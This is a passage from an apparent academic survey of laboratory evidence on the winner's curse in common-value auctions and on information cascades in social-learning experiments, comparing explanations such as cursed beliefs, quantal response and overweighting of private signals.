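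People who return for several sessions do much better. When signals could be up to $18 too high or too low, these "super-experienced" bidders earned $3.37 per auction in groups of four, about half of what standard bidding would have earned. In groups of seven they earned $0.76, about a fifth. They also saw every bid and signal after each auction, which is more feedback than most bidders outside the laboratory could expect.

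This improvement does not show how much any individual learned, because average profits will rise when four people in ten go bankrupt, even if the other six never change how they bid. Harrison and List (2007) note in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments* that researchers did not invite bankrupt bidders to join the super-experienced groups, and that people who had earned very little were unlikely to come back. Avery and Kagel's experiment had 23 inexperienced bidders and 14 experienced ones, so selection could also explain some of the fall in χ from 1.48 to 0.63. Marco Casari, John Ham and John Kagel studied this selection bias in a 2007 paper.

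Removing bankrupt bidders could also hide learning. Lind and Plott suggest that people who have just lost money may be the most likely to become cautious, and an experiment that sends them home keeps those who have not yet learned from a loss. Their procedures avoided this problem, and in four of their five experiments, winners lost money less often after the first ten auctions. In one of the experiments with buyers, winners lost money in eight of the first ten auctions and four of the next ten.

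However, that change was largely luck, because the later signals were more favourable. Average profit rose by about $12.50 per auction between the two halves of the experiment, but profit from standard bidding would have risen by about $14. In the longest experiment, of 40 auctions, winners lost money in five of the first ten and eight of the last ten. People may well learn from their losses, but these results suggest they do so slowly when nobody drops out.

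### Professional bidders

In 1989 Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin invited professionals from the commercial construction industry to take part in auctions for a supply contract, which the lowest bidder wins, so the danger is underestimating the cost. The professionals fell victim to the winner's curse, as students did, even though they bid for a living and had more practice than any student, and even though bidders who lost too much had probably already gone out of business.

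These construction executives evidently survived in their own trade, and Dyer and Kagel (1996), quoted by Harrison and List, gave two reasons. The executives had learned rules of thumb that depended on details of real projects and were of no use in the laboratory. Their industry had also developed ways for bidders to escape the consequences of a mistaken bid, and the theory of one-off auctions leaves these out.

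To study professionals whose skills might transfer, Harrison and List recruited dealers and ordinary visitors at a sports-card show in Tucson for auctions like Kagel and Levin's. Each person bid once, after at least ten practice rounds. Signals could be too high or too low by up to $6 or $12. With four bidders, a winner with the highest signal must bid below it by 60 percent of that maximum error to break even on average, and the standard bid is below the signal by almost 100 percent of the error. Dealers bid below their signals by 93 percent of the maximum error, and visitors by only 40 percent. Dealers also bid less than visitors when there were seven bidders, and in both group sizes they made fewer bids high enough to lose money on average.

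In other auctions, one insider knew the exact value. Dealers are used to knowing more than their customers, but Harrison and List assigned some of them to be less informed bidders in these auctions. The share of dealers' bids that would lose money on average was 24 percentage points higher in this role than in auctions without an insider, but the amount by which their bids exceeded the break-even level did not change significantly.

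In a final test, people at the show bid for an unopened pack of 1990 baseball cards, which sold for about $10 in shops. When one dealer bid against three visitors, and everyone knew this, dealers bid $2.31 less than visitors on average. When dealers bid only against dealers and visitors only against visitors, the gap was $1.21, which could have arisen by chance. Nobody knew the true value of the cards in the pack, so these bids cannot show who suffered the winner's curse, and dealers may have bid less because they knew better where to buy a pack cheaply. The laboratory auctions are stronger evidence that dealers bid more carefully, but they do not show whether experience taught them to do so or whether careless dealers had already left the trade.

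## Auction experiments that separate the causes of overbidding

A sealed bid does not show why the bidder chose it. Someone who bids too much for an object of common value may wrongly believe, for example, that her rivals bid the same amounts whatever they know. She may understand that rivals with good news bid more, but not consider what outbidding them would imply about the object's value. Or she may knowingly overpay because she likes to win. Cursed equilibrium, read literally, explains overbidding by the wrong belief, but a bidder who fails to consider what winning implies can submit exactly the same bid.

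### When the value is the highest signal

In *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) tested beliefs with an auction that has an unusually simple solution. Two bidders each see a whole number from 0 to 10, all equally likely, and the object is worth the higher of the two numbers. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

Suppose your number is 4. The object is worth at least 4, so a lower bid can only hurt you. If you bid 3 and your rival bids 3.50, you miss the chance to pay 3.50 for something worth 4 or more. For the same reason, your rival should not bid below his number. Bidding 6 instead of 4 changes the outcome only when he bids between 4 and 6, and then you win and pay his bid. If he never bids below his number, both numbers are at or below the price, so the object is worth no more than you pay. Bidding 6 can therefore lose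 you money but cannot earn you any, so you should bid your own number.

A higher bid can earn money only if the rival sometimes bids less than his number. If he might bid 5 with a 9, for example, a bid of 6 could get you an object worth 9 for 5. A fully cursed bidder expects bargains of this kind, because she thinks a low bid is as likely to come from a rival with a high number as from one with a low number. With a number *x*, she bids the object's average value given that number alone,

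(x² + x + 110)/22,

which is 5 when *x* is 0, about 6.4 when it is 5, and 10 when it is 10. In the level-k model, a one-step reasoner who thinks her rival bids at random makes the same bid.

The subjects were 134 students at Ohio State University. In the first part, each student bid in 11 auctions against changing opponents, received each of the 11 possible numbers once, and learned no results until the end. In the second part, each student bid in 11 more auctions against a computer that copied her earlier bids. If the computer drew a 4, it bid whatever she had bid with a 4. One group could see their earlier bids on the screen during this part. In another group, nobody was allowed to bid below their own number in either part.

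In the second part, a subject who has been bidding above her numbers knows that her opponent does the same. If she bid high because she believed rivals bid low, she should now lower her bids. Ivanov and colleagues counted a subject as an overbidder if at least 6 of her 11 bids were more than 0.25 above her number but no higher than 10.

| Version | Subjects | Overbidders in the first part | Still overbidders against themselves | Switched to bidding their number or less |
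|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bids not shown | 62 | 25 | 14 | 6 |
| Earlier bids shown | 46 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| Low bids not allowed | 26 | 19 | 14 | 3 |

Overall, 38 of 62 overbidders remained overbidders, and only 13 switched to bidding their number or less. The others began to bid above 10 or followed no clear pattern. In the version without a reminder, the median bids of those who remained overbidders did not fall from the first part to the second. Depending on the version, only 15 to 23 percent of these people's later bids were best responses to their own earlier bids, and they gave up about $3 each in expected profit.

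The version that banned low bids is a test in itself, because no opponent could be offering a bargain. Even so, 61 percent of bids in its first part were overbids, compared with 43 percent in the other versions. The rate was probably higher because people who would have bid low had to choose something else. The average size of the overbids was almost the same.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that beliefs about rivals are unlikely to cause the winner's curse among beginners, though they leave open three possible defences of cursed equilibrium. First, people might follow a fixed rule of thumb that happens to produce cursed bids. Second, cursed equilibrium might be a good description of people who update their estimates badly, although its formal definition concerns beliefs. Accepting either of these defences means abandoning the claim that bidders hold cursed beliefs. Third, people might overlook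 the link between signals and bids equally in every version of the experiment, but this would have to include subjects who were looking at a number-by-number list of their own bids.

### Mistakes that cost nothing

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A Comment on "Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?"*, reply that this conclusion depends on a misuse of theory, and that beliefs can explain some of the observations. One difficulty is that a bid above one's own number is not always a mistake. For example, a fully cursed subject bid 5 or more with every number in the first part. If she draws a 1 in the second part and understands how the computer bids, she can bid 4 without risk, because the computer never bids below 5 and all bids below 5 are therefore equally good.

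Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, list the best responses to such a player. According to their list, she could bid more than 0.25 above her number with 8 of the 11 numbers and still be best responding to her own earlier bids, so the count of persistent overbidders could include people who had corrected their beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Shimoji also reclassified the subjects using a broader definition of an overbidder, and found that this group clearly overbid in the second part with only 4 of the 11 numbers.

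The objection weakens the count of overbidders more than it weakens the conclusion. Ivanov and colleagues also checked each later bid against the subject's earlier ones. This test treats harmless overbids as correct, yet more than three quarters of the persistent overbidders' bids failed it.

Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 46 students at Caltech, who could all see their earlier bids in the second part. In the two comparable Ohio groups, 27 percent of subjects had bid 100 or more at least once for an object that could not be worth more than 10, and some had bid the maximum of a million, whereas only 12 of 1,012 bids at Caltech exceeded 10. But typical bids were again above the standard prediction. With numbers below 5, the median bid stayed at about 3 to 5, and with higher numbers it was slightly above the number. The median again changed little when people bid against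 themselves.

The researchers explain this pattern with the quantal response model, in which costlier errors are rarer. If your rival bids exactly his number, you can bid any amount above yours and never pay more than the object is worth. Overbidding therefore costs nothing against a perfect opponent, whereas underbidding means missing profitable purchases, so people who avoid costly errors will tend to err upwards. In the model, the probability of a bid is proportional to

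exp(λ × expected payoff),

where λ (lambda) measures how strongly a person responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 she bids at random.

The same model predicts little change in the second part. A person with a low λ bids erratically in both parts. A person with a high λ bid close to her numbers in the first part and now faces a computer that does the same, against which higher bids are harmless. Stable bids are therefore weaker evidence against cursed beliefs than they seem.

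Camerer and colleagues tested how much beliefs add to a model's fit by scoring models on a scale where 0 is the fit of random choice and 100 is a perfect match with the observed bid frequencies. Each model allowed λ to differ between people.

| Model | Caltech data | Ohio data |
|---|---|---|
| Random error alone | 54 | 56 |
| Random error and cursed beliefs | 58 | 59 |
| Random error and level-k beliefs | 59 | 61 |

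The improvements over random error alone were statistically significant but small. The best-fitting χ was 0.2 at Caltech and 0.5 in Ohio. For 31 of the 46 Caltech students, the researchers could not tell which of the three models fitted best.

This only partly rescues the belief-based accounts. Camerer and colleagues themselves find that every model in which people respond perfectly to their beliefs, right or wrong, fails badly. In the second part, 36 of the 46 Caltech students clearly did not best-respond to their own earlier bids. The combined model also assumes that a cursed bidder stays cursed when she knows exactly how the computer will bid. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that people make the same mistake against computers with known rules. That is a reasonable defence of χ as a measure of poor inference, but a bidder who knows her opponent's strategy and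 still fails to use it doesn't have a false belief about that strategy.

### Bidding against a copy of oneself

Nagel, Niederle and Vespa used the same method in *Decomposing the Winner's Curse* (2025), which Cohen and Li cite against the literal reading of cursed equilibrium. A bidder who remembers bidding more when her signal was high can hardly believe that the bids of a copy of herself are unrelated to its signals, though she could believe this about a stranger. If such a belief caused overbidding, people should stop overbidding against copies of themselves, but they continue to make similar errors.

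Cohen and Li suggest that a cursed bidder simplifies the auction by thinking about one part of it at a time. She considers how her own estimate should affect her bid and how her rival's estimate affects his, but neglects what his estimate implies about the object's value to her. On this account, χ measures how much she neglects that implication, and describing her rivals' strategies to her will not help unless the description prompts her to consider it.

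### Removing the need to think about winning

If the difficulty is working out what winning implies, people should do better when the auction's rules make that reasoning unnecessary. *The Winner's Curse: Conditional Reasoning & Belief Formation* (Koch and Penczynski, 2015) tests this with two games.

In their auction game, one of two bidders receives a signal 3 above the object's value and the other a signal 3 below it. Neither knows which signal she has. A bidder who sees 100 knows the object is worth 97 or 103. She may bid anything from 92 to 108, and the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid.

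If a bidder bids 98 and her rival also bids 2 below his signal, she wins only when she has the higher signal. The object is then worth 97, so she loses 1, even though her bid is below the object's average value of 100. Because the signals are 6 apart, either bidder can usually bid a little less and still win whenever her signal is the higher one. Both therefore have a reason to keep lowering their bids until they reach the limit of 8 below their signals. Each then wins half the time and makes 5 when she wins, for an average of 2.5.

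The transformed game has no private signals. Both players learn that the object is worth 97 or 103, and the rules spell out what each kind of win brings:

- a player who bids at least 6 more than her rival wins for certain, and is equally likely to get either value;
- if the bids are less than 6 apart, a coin toss decides who wins, and the winner gets the lower value;
- a player who bids at least 6 less than her rival gets nothing.

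The best responses are the same as in the auction, and both players should again bid 92. In the auction, though, a bidder has to work out for herself that if she wins narrowly, the value is the lower one.

Against human opponents, people avoided the winner's curse more often in the transformed game. Koch and Penczynski also made beliefs easier to form by having subjects play naive computers whose strategy they knew. This lowered bids in the auction game too, and bids were still lower when subjects went on to play against people. The transformed game and the computer opponents had effects of similar size. When subjects had both, their behaviour came close to the theoretical prediction.

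The transformation removes the need to think about what winning implies, but it also gives both players the same information. Koch and Penczynski doubt that this second change matters, since the correct strategy is the same whatever a player's signal, and most subjects didn't seem to form beliefs about their opponents. They also mention an experiment by Levin and Reiss (2012) in which the payment rule adjusted for the bad news in winning, but people still suffered the winner's curse.

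The benefit of known computer opponents seems to conflict with the findings of Ivanov and colleagues, whose subjects bid no more carefully against copies of themselves. But a computer with a simple announced strategy is easier to respond to than a list of one's own bids, which may follow no clear rule. Overbidding is also often harmless in the highest-signal auction, so those subjects had less reason to correct it. Koch and Penczynski conclude that forming a belief and working out what winning means are each difficult, and that doing both at once is especially hard.

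### Seeing that nobody else has bid

Auctioneers can also prompt this reasoning without changing what a bidder knows or ought to do. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone stops the clock and buys at the price shown. *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning* (Levin, Peck and Ivanov, 2015) compared this format with a sealed auction and with a "silent" clock, which runs until every bidder has chosen a stopping price and doesn't show whether anyone else has already stopped. In theory the three formats are equivalent, and cursed equilibrium, level-k and quantal response each predict that bids will not differ between them, provided that people's χ, level or λ does not depend on the format.

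Six people bid in each auction, and signals could be up to 24 too high or too low. If the bidder with the highest signal wins, her signal is about 17 too high on average. The standard bid is about 24 below the signal, so she would earn about 7 on average.

Winners instead lost an average of 7.04 with the silent clock and 5.74 with sealed bids, but only 2.38 in the ordinary Dutch auction. As the price falls in the Dutch auction, a bidder who is thinking of stopping the clock can see that nobody else has stopped it yet, which should make her wonder whether the others have lower signals. With a silent clock or a sealed bid, she has to think of that situation herself.

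The excitement of watching a price fall can't explain the difference, because people with silent clocks also watched it fall and behaved almost exactly like people who made sealed bids. The researchers also ran all three formats with each bidder knowing in advance what the object was worth to her. In those auctions, winning gave a bidder no reason to think the object was worth less, and the format made no difference.

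Before the auctions, subjects answered card questions meant to separate two skills. One is recognising which event to think about, which Levin and colleagues call non-probabilistic reasoning. The other is Bayesian updating, or adjusting a probability correctly once they have identified that event.

One deck had two cards, one black on both sides and the other black on one side and white on the other. The computer picked a card and a side at random. If the visible side is black, the hidden side is black with probability 2/3, because two of the three black sides have black behind them. Most people said one half. People also stated how much an expert should pay to see the visible side before guessing the hidden side's colour, if she wins a prize for a correct guess. The right answer is nothing, because black is the best guess whatever she sees, and people can notice this without any calculation.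 Many answers were far too high.

People who updated better bid further below their signals in the silent and sealed auctions, and so did people who made smaller errors on the payment questions. Both relationships remained after the researchers controlled for college entrance test scores, and neither appeared when bidders knew what the object was worth to them. A bidder apparently needs to see that winning matters and then judge how much it matters. If she does only the first, she may bid 10 below her signal when she would have to bid 17 below it just to break even on average. Levin and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the payment questions probably do not test the same reasoning that the auctions require, so the evidence from the three formats is stronger than the evidence from individual differences.

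### Watching rivals drop out

In an open ascending auction, the price rises and bidders leave when it gets too high for them, so the remaining bidders can learn about their rivals' signals from when they leave. Suppose signals can be up to 18 above or below the object's value, and a bidder with a signal of 110 sees the first rival leave at 90. If he left when the price reached his own signal, the object is worth at most 108, and her own signal implies that it is worth at least 92. If hers is the highest signal, her best estimate is now 100, which is 10 less than her estimate from her signal alone.

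Levin, Kagel and Richard (1996), in *Revenue Effects and Information Processing in English Common Value Auctions*, found that people overbid less in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid ones. When other bidders drop out, those with high signals learn that they have probably been too optimistic. Cursed equilibrium, which treats seen and unseen actions alike, does not predict this improvement.

In common-value auctions, the open format may help partly by making the bidder's decision easier, as well as by letting bidders learn from departures. Levin and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987), in which bidders knew exactly what the object was worth to them. In sealed auctions where the winner paid the second-highest bid, people bid more than this value, although doing so could never help them. In ascending auctions the overbidding almost disappeared. These bidders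 had nothing to learn about the value, but their decision was easier because they only had to decide at each price whether to stay in.

### A taste for victory

In *The Value of Victory* (2008), Wouter van den Bos and colleagues argue that people may overbid for the satisfaction of beating another person, rather than because they fail to work something out. Their subjects bid close to the rational prediction against a computer but overbid against other people, even in auctions where they no longer had to work out the correct strategy themselves. The researchers infer that people attach a value to beating a human rival that they do not attach to beating a machine.

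Some other observations are easier to explain this way than as poor inference. Charness, Levin and Schmeidler, whose work Levin and colleagues also review, gave all bidders the same public information about an object and asked them to estimate its value. Many bid more than their own estimates. Bidders who merely failed to recognize that winning is bad news about the object's value would have no reason to do that.

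If people overbid mainly because they enjoy beating other people, they should overbid much less against a computer. In the experiment by Ivanov and colleagues, 17 subjects made most of their bids above 10 when they faced other people, and 24 did so against the computer. But subjects learned no results until the end, so they could not enjoy each win as it happened, which may have weakened any such motive. Charness and Levin also found overbidding in their card game, which had no opponent.

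A taste for victory also does not easily explain why overbidding varies when people face the same kind of rival. Bidders in the Dutch auction and bidders with silent clocks could both beat other people, but those in the Dutch auction lost much less money. In Koch and Penczynski's games, people bid more sensibly against human rivals once the rules explained what a win would bring. Their bids also fell when they faced computers, as van den Bos and colleagues would expect, but stayed lower when they then faced people, which suggests that they had learned something about the auction. In the ascending auctions with known values, people could have stayed in and paid extra for the pleasure of winning, but they seldom did.

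The desire to beat others probably raises bids in some auctions and may explain much of the difference that van den Bos and colleagues found. It cannot explain most of the overbidding in the other experiments, because making the reasoning easier often reduced losses even though bidders still faced human rivals.

*The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022) compared an ordinary common-value auction with a strategically equivalent one in which bidders were uncertain about a probability, such as the chance that a ticket will pay a fixed prize. People overbid substantially when the value was uncertain, but their bids were consistent with the standard equilibrium when the probability was uncertain. Neither a love of winning nor a failure to consider what winning implies easily explains this difference, because either should cause overbidding in both auctions. Ngangoué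 and Schotter attribute the difference to how people make their estimates in the two auctions, so the size of the winner's curse can depend on how an auctioneer describes the uncertainty as well as on what bidders know about one another.

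## Learning from the guesses of people who went before

In experiments on social learning, people see what others have chosen before they choose for themselves, whereas bidders in a sealed auction have to imagine what their rivals know. Nobody in these experiments gains by outbidding or misleading anyone else. Each person has to combine other people's guesses with a ball of her own, as Bob does in the urn example. Because she sees the earlier guesses, a failure to imagine unseen events cannot explain her mistakes. Players in Cohen and Li's sequential model learn from whatever they observe, so the model implies that people should read the earlier guesses correctly.

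### Two guesses against one ball

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, asked people to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person privately saw one ball from that urn, learned all the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct answer. In the version that later researchers copied most, six people guessed in each round, each urn was equally likely to be used, and a ball's colour matched the urn two times in three.

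Suppose the first person says "red". She must have drawn a red ball, so the odds on the red urn are 2:1. If the second person draws red, she says "red" too. If she draws blue, the odds return to 1:1 and she can say either colour. The third person then hears "red, red" and draws a blue ball. If the second person would have named her own colour in a tie, the two guesses are worth two red balls, and the odds are

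2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or 2:1 for red.

The third person should therefore say "red" and will be right two times in three. If the second person would have tossed a coin in a tie, her "red" is weaker evidence. She would say it with probability 5/6 if the urn is red and 2/3 if it is blue, a ratio of 5:4. The odds for the third person then fall from 2:1 to 5:4, so the third person should still say "red".

A cursed third person may not follow the first two guesses. By Eyster and Rabin's formula, she gives the red urn a probability of 2/3 − χ/3 if people break ties by naming the colour of their own ball. She therefore names her own ball's colour if χ is above ½.

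If the third person says "red" whichever ball she draws, her guess tells the fourth person nothing. The fourth person has the same two useful guesses to go on and should also say "red", as should everyone after her. This run of copying is an information cascade, and it is wrong if the first two balls were misleading. When tied people always name their own colour, the chance that a cascade settles on the wrong urn is

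(1/3)² / [(2/3)² + (1/3)²] = 1/5,

however many people are waiting to guess. If balls match the urn only five times in nine, the chance is 39 percent.

Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) reanalysed 45 of the six-person sequences in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*. They counted a cascade as started once one colour led by two informative guesses. By this measure, 64 percent of the sequences had a cascade that lasted to the sixth guess, and in another 27 percent somebody broke the cascade.

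A run of identical guesses is weak evidence of copying, though, because it also occurs when several people draw the same colour. People who draw the other colour during a cascade provide a better test. More than a quarter of them went against the cascade, compared with nearly 5 percent of those whose ball agreed with it. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether cascades come from Bayesian reasoning and found little sign that they do. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their subjects' guesses much better.

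### What following others would have paid

A subject who draws a blue ball and guesses blue after two earlier guesses of red may have good reason to. If the earlier guessers were careless, their guesses are weaker evidence than two red balls would be. In a pooled analysis of 13 experiments, Weizsäcker accounted for this by measuring what each choice would have earned, and found that people follow others only when the odds in favor of doing so are about 2:1 or better.

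He sorted the decisions into situations, each defined by the experiment, the earlier guesses and the subject's own ball. For each situation, he calculated how often the ball was misleading. For example, if 50 people in one experiment drew a blue ball after hearing "red, red", and the urn was red for 31 of them, saying "red" would have won 62 percent of the time. Frequent mistakes by the earlier guessers lower this percentage, so the method allows for those mistakes without a theory of how the guessers reasoned.

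Weizsäcker then compared this percentage with the share of people who went against their own ball. People who judge the odds correctly should go against it more than half the time whenever that would win more than half the time. In his data on 21,670 decisions, the share reached one half only when going against one's own ball would have won 68 percent of the time. When following others was the better choice, people made it 44 percent of the time. They earned 53 percent of the prize money available in those situations, according to the working-paper version of Weizsäcker's study, compared with the 50 percent they could have earned by tossing a coin. Although they chose wrongly more often than not, they did better than a coin toss because they followed others more often when it paid more.

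People made the better choice 29 percentage points less often when most of the earlier guesses contradicted their own ball, according to Weizsäcker's appendix. After he allowed for how much the better choice was worth, 14 to 20 points of this gap remained. When all the earlier guesses agreed, the first few people to face them mostly guessed according to their own balls, but later people were fairly quick to follow the earlier guesses. People followed much less when the earlier guesses were mixed but still favoured the other urn.

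### Luck in the draws

In a comment, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that Weizsäcker's percentages depend on luck as well as on people's behaviour. The experimenters told subjects how likely each urn was and how often a ball would match it, but in a limited number of rounds the red urn might come up 60 percent of the time, or an unusual number of balls might be misleading. Following others would then have paid more than anyone could have expected, and Weizsäcker's method would count a sensible refusal to follow as a mistake.

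The first person in a sequence has nobody to follow, so she should always name the colour of her ball. But in four of the treatments, the percentages imply that she would have done better to name the other colour.

Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors also applied Weizsäcker's method to simulated people who judged the odds correctly but made random errors, though fewer when errors cost more. Such people should reach the halfway point when going against their own ball wins exactly half the time. The method instead put that point at 56 percent when they made few errors and at 66 percent when they made many, so it would have indicated a bias they didn't have.

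To remove the luck, the critics used the chances the experimenters had announced for the urns and balls, and took from the data only how often people with each ball made each guess. Their collection has 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people and overlaps with Weizsäcker's by about 95 percent.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning at which half the people go against their own ball | 68% | 61% |
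| The same chance as odds | 2.1:1 | 1.6:1 |
| People making the better choice when it is to follow others | 44% | 60% |

The bias is smaller by this measure but still statistically clear. When people should have followed others, they earned 87 percent of what the better choice would have paid. When they should have relied on their own ball, they chose correctly 92 percent of the time and earned 93 percent of what was available. The critics confirm that people do worse when earlier guesses contradict their ball, but they find no sign that unanimous guesses are easier to interpret. People follow unanimous guesses more often because doing so earns them more.

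Luck may not explain the whole difference between the two estimates. In one check, Weizsäcker kept only the situations that arose more than 100 times, where luck should matter less. The line fitted to those 7,291 decisions still reaches one half at about 66 percent. But only a few large experiments contain such common situations, so this figure may not hold for the rest.

The size of the bias also varies between experiments. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel collected almost 20,000 decisions in a single large experiment and report that subjects showed almost no tendency to favour their own ball. The pooled data are good evidence that people usually follow others too little, but a threshold of 2:1 is probably too high, and no single threshold is likely to fit every group of subjects.

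### Paying for a ball of one's own

In *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) charged participants a small fee for each private signal. Participants' choices about whether to buy a signal could then indicate how much they trusted earlier guesses.

In the standard equilibrium, only the first person buys a ball. Suppose again that balls match the urn two times in three. After the first person says "red", the second can win two times in three by copying her. Buying a red ball would not change her guess, and buying a blue one would leave her with a tie, where "red" is still as good a guess as "blue". No ball can improve on copying, so she should not pay for one. The third person can work out that the second guess was only a copy, so she should not buy one either. Even if she thinks the second person did buy a ball, two red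 balls outweigh any single ball she could buy.

In the experiment, people bought fewer signals as a run of identical guesses grew longer, but they still bought too many.

Doubts about the earlier guessers could explain this. If the first person names her ball's colour only nine times in ten, copying her wins 63.3 percent of the time, while buying a ball and following it wins 66.7 percent. The ball is then worth buying if it costs less than a thirtieth of the prize. So people who overestimate how often others make this mistake will buy balls they do not need.

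Kübler and Weizsäcker tested this with a statistical model that estimates a separate error rate for each step of reasoning. The first step is a person's own choice, the second is her view of how the previous person chose, and the third is her view of what the previous person thought about the person before. The estimated errors grew significantly at the higher steps, and people seemed to reason through only a few steps. They acted as if the others were more careless than they really were, and as if the others gave even less credit to the people before them. Unlike a cursed person, someone who reasons this way understands that guesses depend on balls, but she trusts the guesses too little.

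### Cascades that break

In sequences of six people, a cascade has little time to collapse. Goeree and colleagues had students at Caltech and UCLA guess in sequences of 20 or 40. Each student saw the colour of a ball from a computerised urn, and earned $1 for a correct guess or 10 cents for a wrong one. In theory, almost every sequence should contain one cascade that starts within the first few guesses and never ends.

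| Balls matching the urn | People in sequence | Sequences | Sequences whose first cascade never broke | Average number of cascades | Average length of a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 in 9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 in 9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 in 9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

The first cascade lasted to the end in only 25 of the 322 sequences. In 84 percent of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball of the other colour. A break is therefore informative, and people treated it that way. About three quarters of those who guessed next named the colour of their own ball.

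People who ignore informative earlier guesses do worse themselves, but they help those who come later. During a wrong cascade, most people draw balls that contradict it, so wrong cascades tend to break sooner than correct ones. In the sequences of 40 with more accurate balls, wrong cascades lasted 5.5 guesses on average and correct ones 8.3. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21 percent of the time, whereas fewer than 6 percent of correct cascades gave way to a wrong one. Later cascades were more likely to be correct than earlier ones. Some people might deliberately guess the colour they drew to help those behind them, since a copied guess gives others no new evidence.

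Goeree and colleagues use the quantal response model to explain these cycles. The model assumes that people make an error less often when it costs them more, so people whose ball contradicts a cascade will break it more often than people whose ball agrees with it. Every guess then carries at least a little information, and in a long enough sequence the group's belief settles on the truth.

Random error alone does not fit the data well enough. It implies that people whose evidence was tied should choose either colour equally often, but 85 percent of them chose the colour of their own ball. The researchers therefore used a model in which people count their own ball as α balls, where α = 1 is correct. The best-fitting value was 2.46. At that value, a ball that is right two times in three counts as if it were right about 85 percent of the time, and it outweighs two contrary guesses.

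They also tried two other explanations. In one, people think that others respond less reliably to payoffs than they do. This improved the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 14 points, compared with 184 for overweighting one's own ball. Once the model included overweighting, adding doubts about others improved it by only another 4 points. In the other explanation, people differ in how many steps they reason. This fitted better when combined with the rest of the model and lowered α to 1.81, but it did not remove the overweighting.

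This result seems to conflict with that of Kübler and Weizsäcker, who attribute similar behaviour to low opinions of other people's reasoning. Each model leaves out part of the other's explanation, and it is hard to decide between them from guesses alone. Bob will favour the same urn whether he counts his own ball as two and a half balls or counts it correctly and gives everyone else's evidence two fifths of its proper weight. To learn which he is doing, an experimenter has to ask him, before he sees his own ball, what he believes.

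### Beliefs before and after the private signal

In the earlier example with the seven-to-three urns, suppose Ann, who always names the colour she drew, says "red", and Bob then draws a blue ball. The table compares the correct beliefs with those Bob would hold if he made one of three mistakes: being half-cursed, supposing that Ann names the other colour one time in five, or counting his own ball as one and a half balls.

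| Bob's mistake | Belief in red after Ann's guess | Belief in red after his own blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% |
| Half-cursed | 60% | 39% |
| Doubts Ann's competence | 62% | 41% |
| Overweights his own ball | 70% | 40% |

All three mistakes lead Bob to say "blue" and leave him with almost the same final belief. His belief before he draws shows whether he overweights his own ball, but it does little to distinguish cursedness from doubt. To distinguish those two, the experimenter could replace Ann with a computer whose rule Bob knows.

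In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* (De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues, 2022), subjects took turns predicting the value of a good. The second person made one prediction after seeing the first person's, and another after also seeing her own private signal.

The design relies on the fact that Bob's opinion of Ann, whatever it is, should already be part of his first belief. His own ball is separate evidence about the urn, so by Bayes' rule it should multiply his odds by 7:3 if it is red and by 3:7 if it is blue, even if he is cursed or distrusts Ann. For example, if he was 65 percent sure of red after hearing Ann, his belief should rise to 81 percent with a red ball and fall to 44 percent with a blue one.

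People gave the signal the weight that Bayes' rule requires when it agreed with their first belief, but too much weight when it contradicted that belief. In the example, Bob's belief would rise to about 81 percent after a red ball, as Bayes' rule requires, but fall well below the Bayesian 44 percent after a blue one. This counts against simple overconfidence, because someone who always treats her own ball as two and a half balls should also overreact to signals that agree with her first belief.

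De Filippis and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how rational their predecessor was and revise their view when their own evidence conflicts with the predecessor's guess. Bob at first takes Ann's guess fairly seriously. A red ball gives him no reason to reconsider, but a blue one makes him suspect that she was careless, so he largely disregards her guess. An ordinary Bayesian would instead have given her possible carelessness a fixed weight from the start. Bob keeps several views of Ann in mind and uses the one that best fits what he has seen. De Filippis and colleagues tested this account directly in another experiment and found support for it.

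If they are right, people doubt others only when others' guesses conflict with their own evidence, so it is hard to treat doubt about others and overweighting of one's own evidence as rival explanations. That would also explain why Goeree and colleagues, whose model gives people a fixed opinion of others, find little role for doubt.

Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of Information Cascades*, found that during a cascade people became more confident in the favoured urn with each further guess for it, and that their own guesses closely matched their stated beliefs. Fully cursed people would show no such rise. In the standard equilibrium, confidence should stop rising once the cascade has started, because later guesses are copies. But some people do name their own colour during a cascade, so a further guess for the favoured urn carries some information. People may also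 overcount copied guesses by treating each as fresh evidence, an error modelled by Eyster and Rabin (2007) in *Notes on Inferential Naivety in Games*.

### When the evidence needs no interpretation

Inferring Ann's ball from her guess takes some thought, but if she shows Bob the ball, he has nothing to infer. If he still underweights her evidence, the reason must be something other than the difficulty of inferring it.

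Conlon and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Not Learning from Others*. Participants earned money for accurately guessing the make-up of an urn, using balls they had drawn from it themselves and balls a teammate had drawn. Their guesses responded much less to the teammate's draws than to their own, although both were equally informative. This happened when they had to learn about the teammate's draws by talking, when the experimenter told them exactly what the teammate had drawn, and even when they watched the teammate draw the balls.

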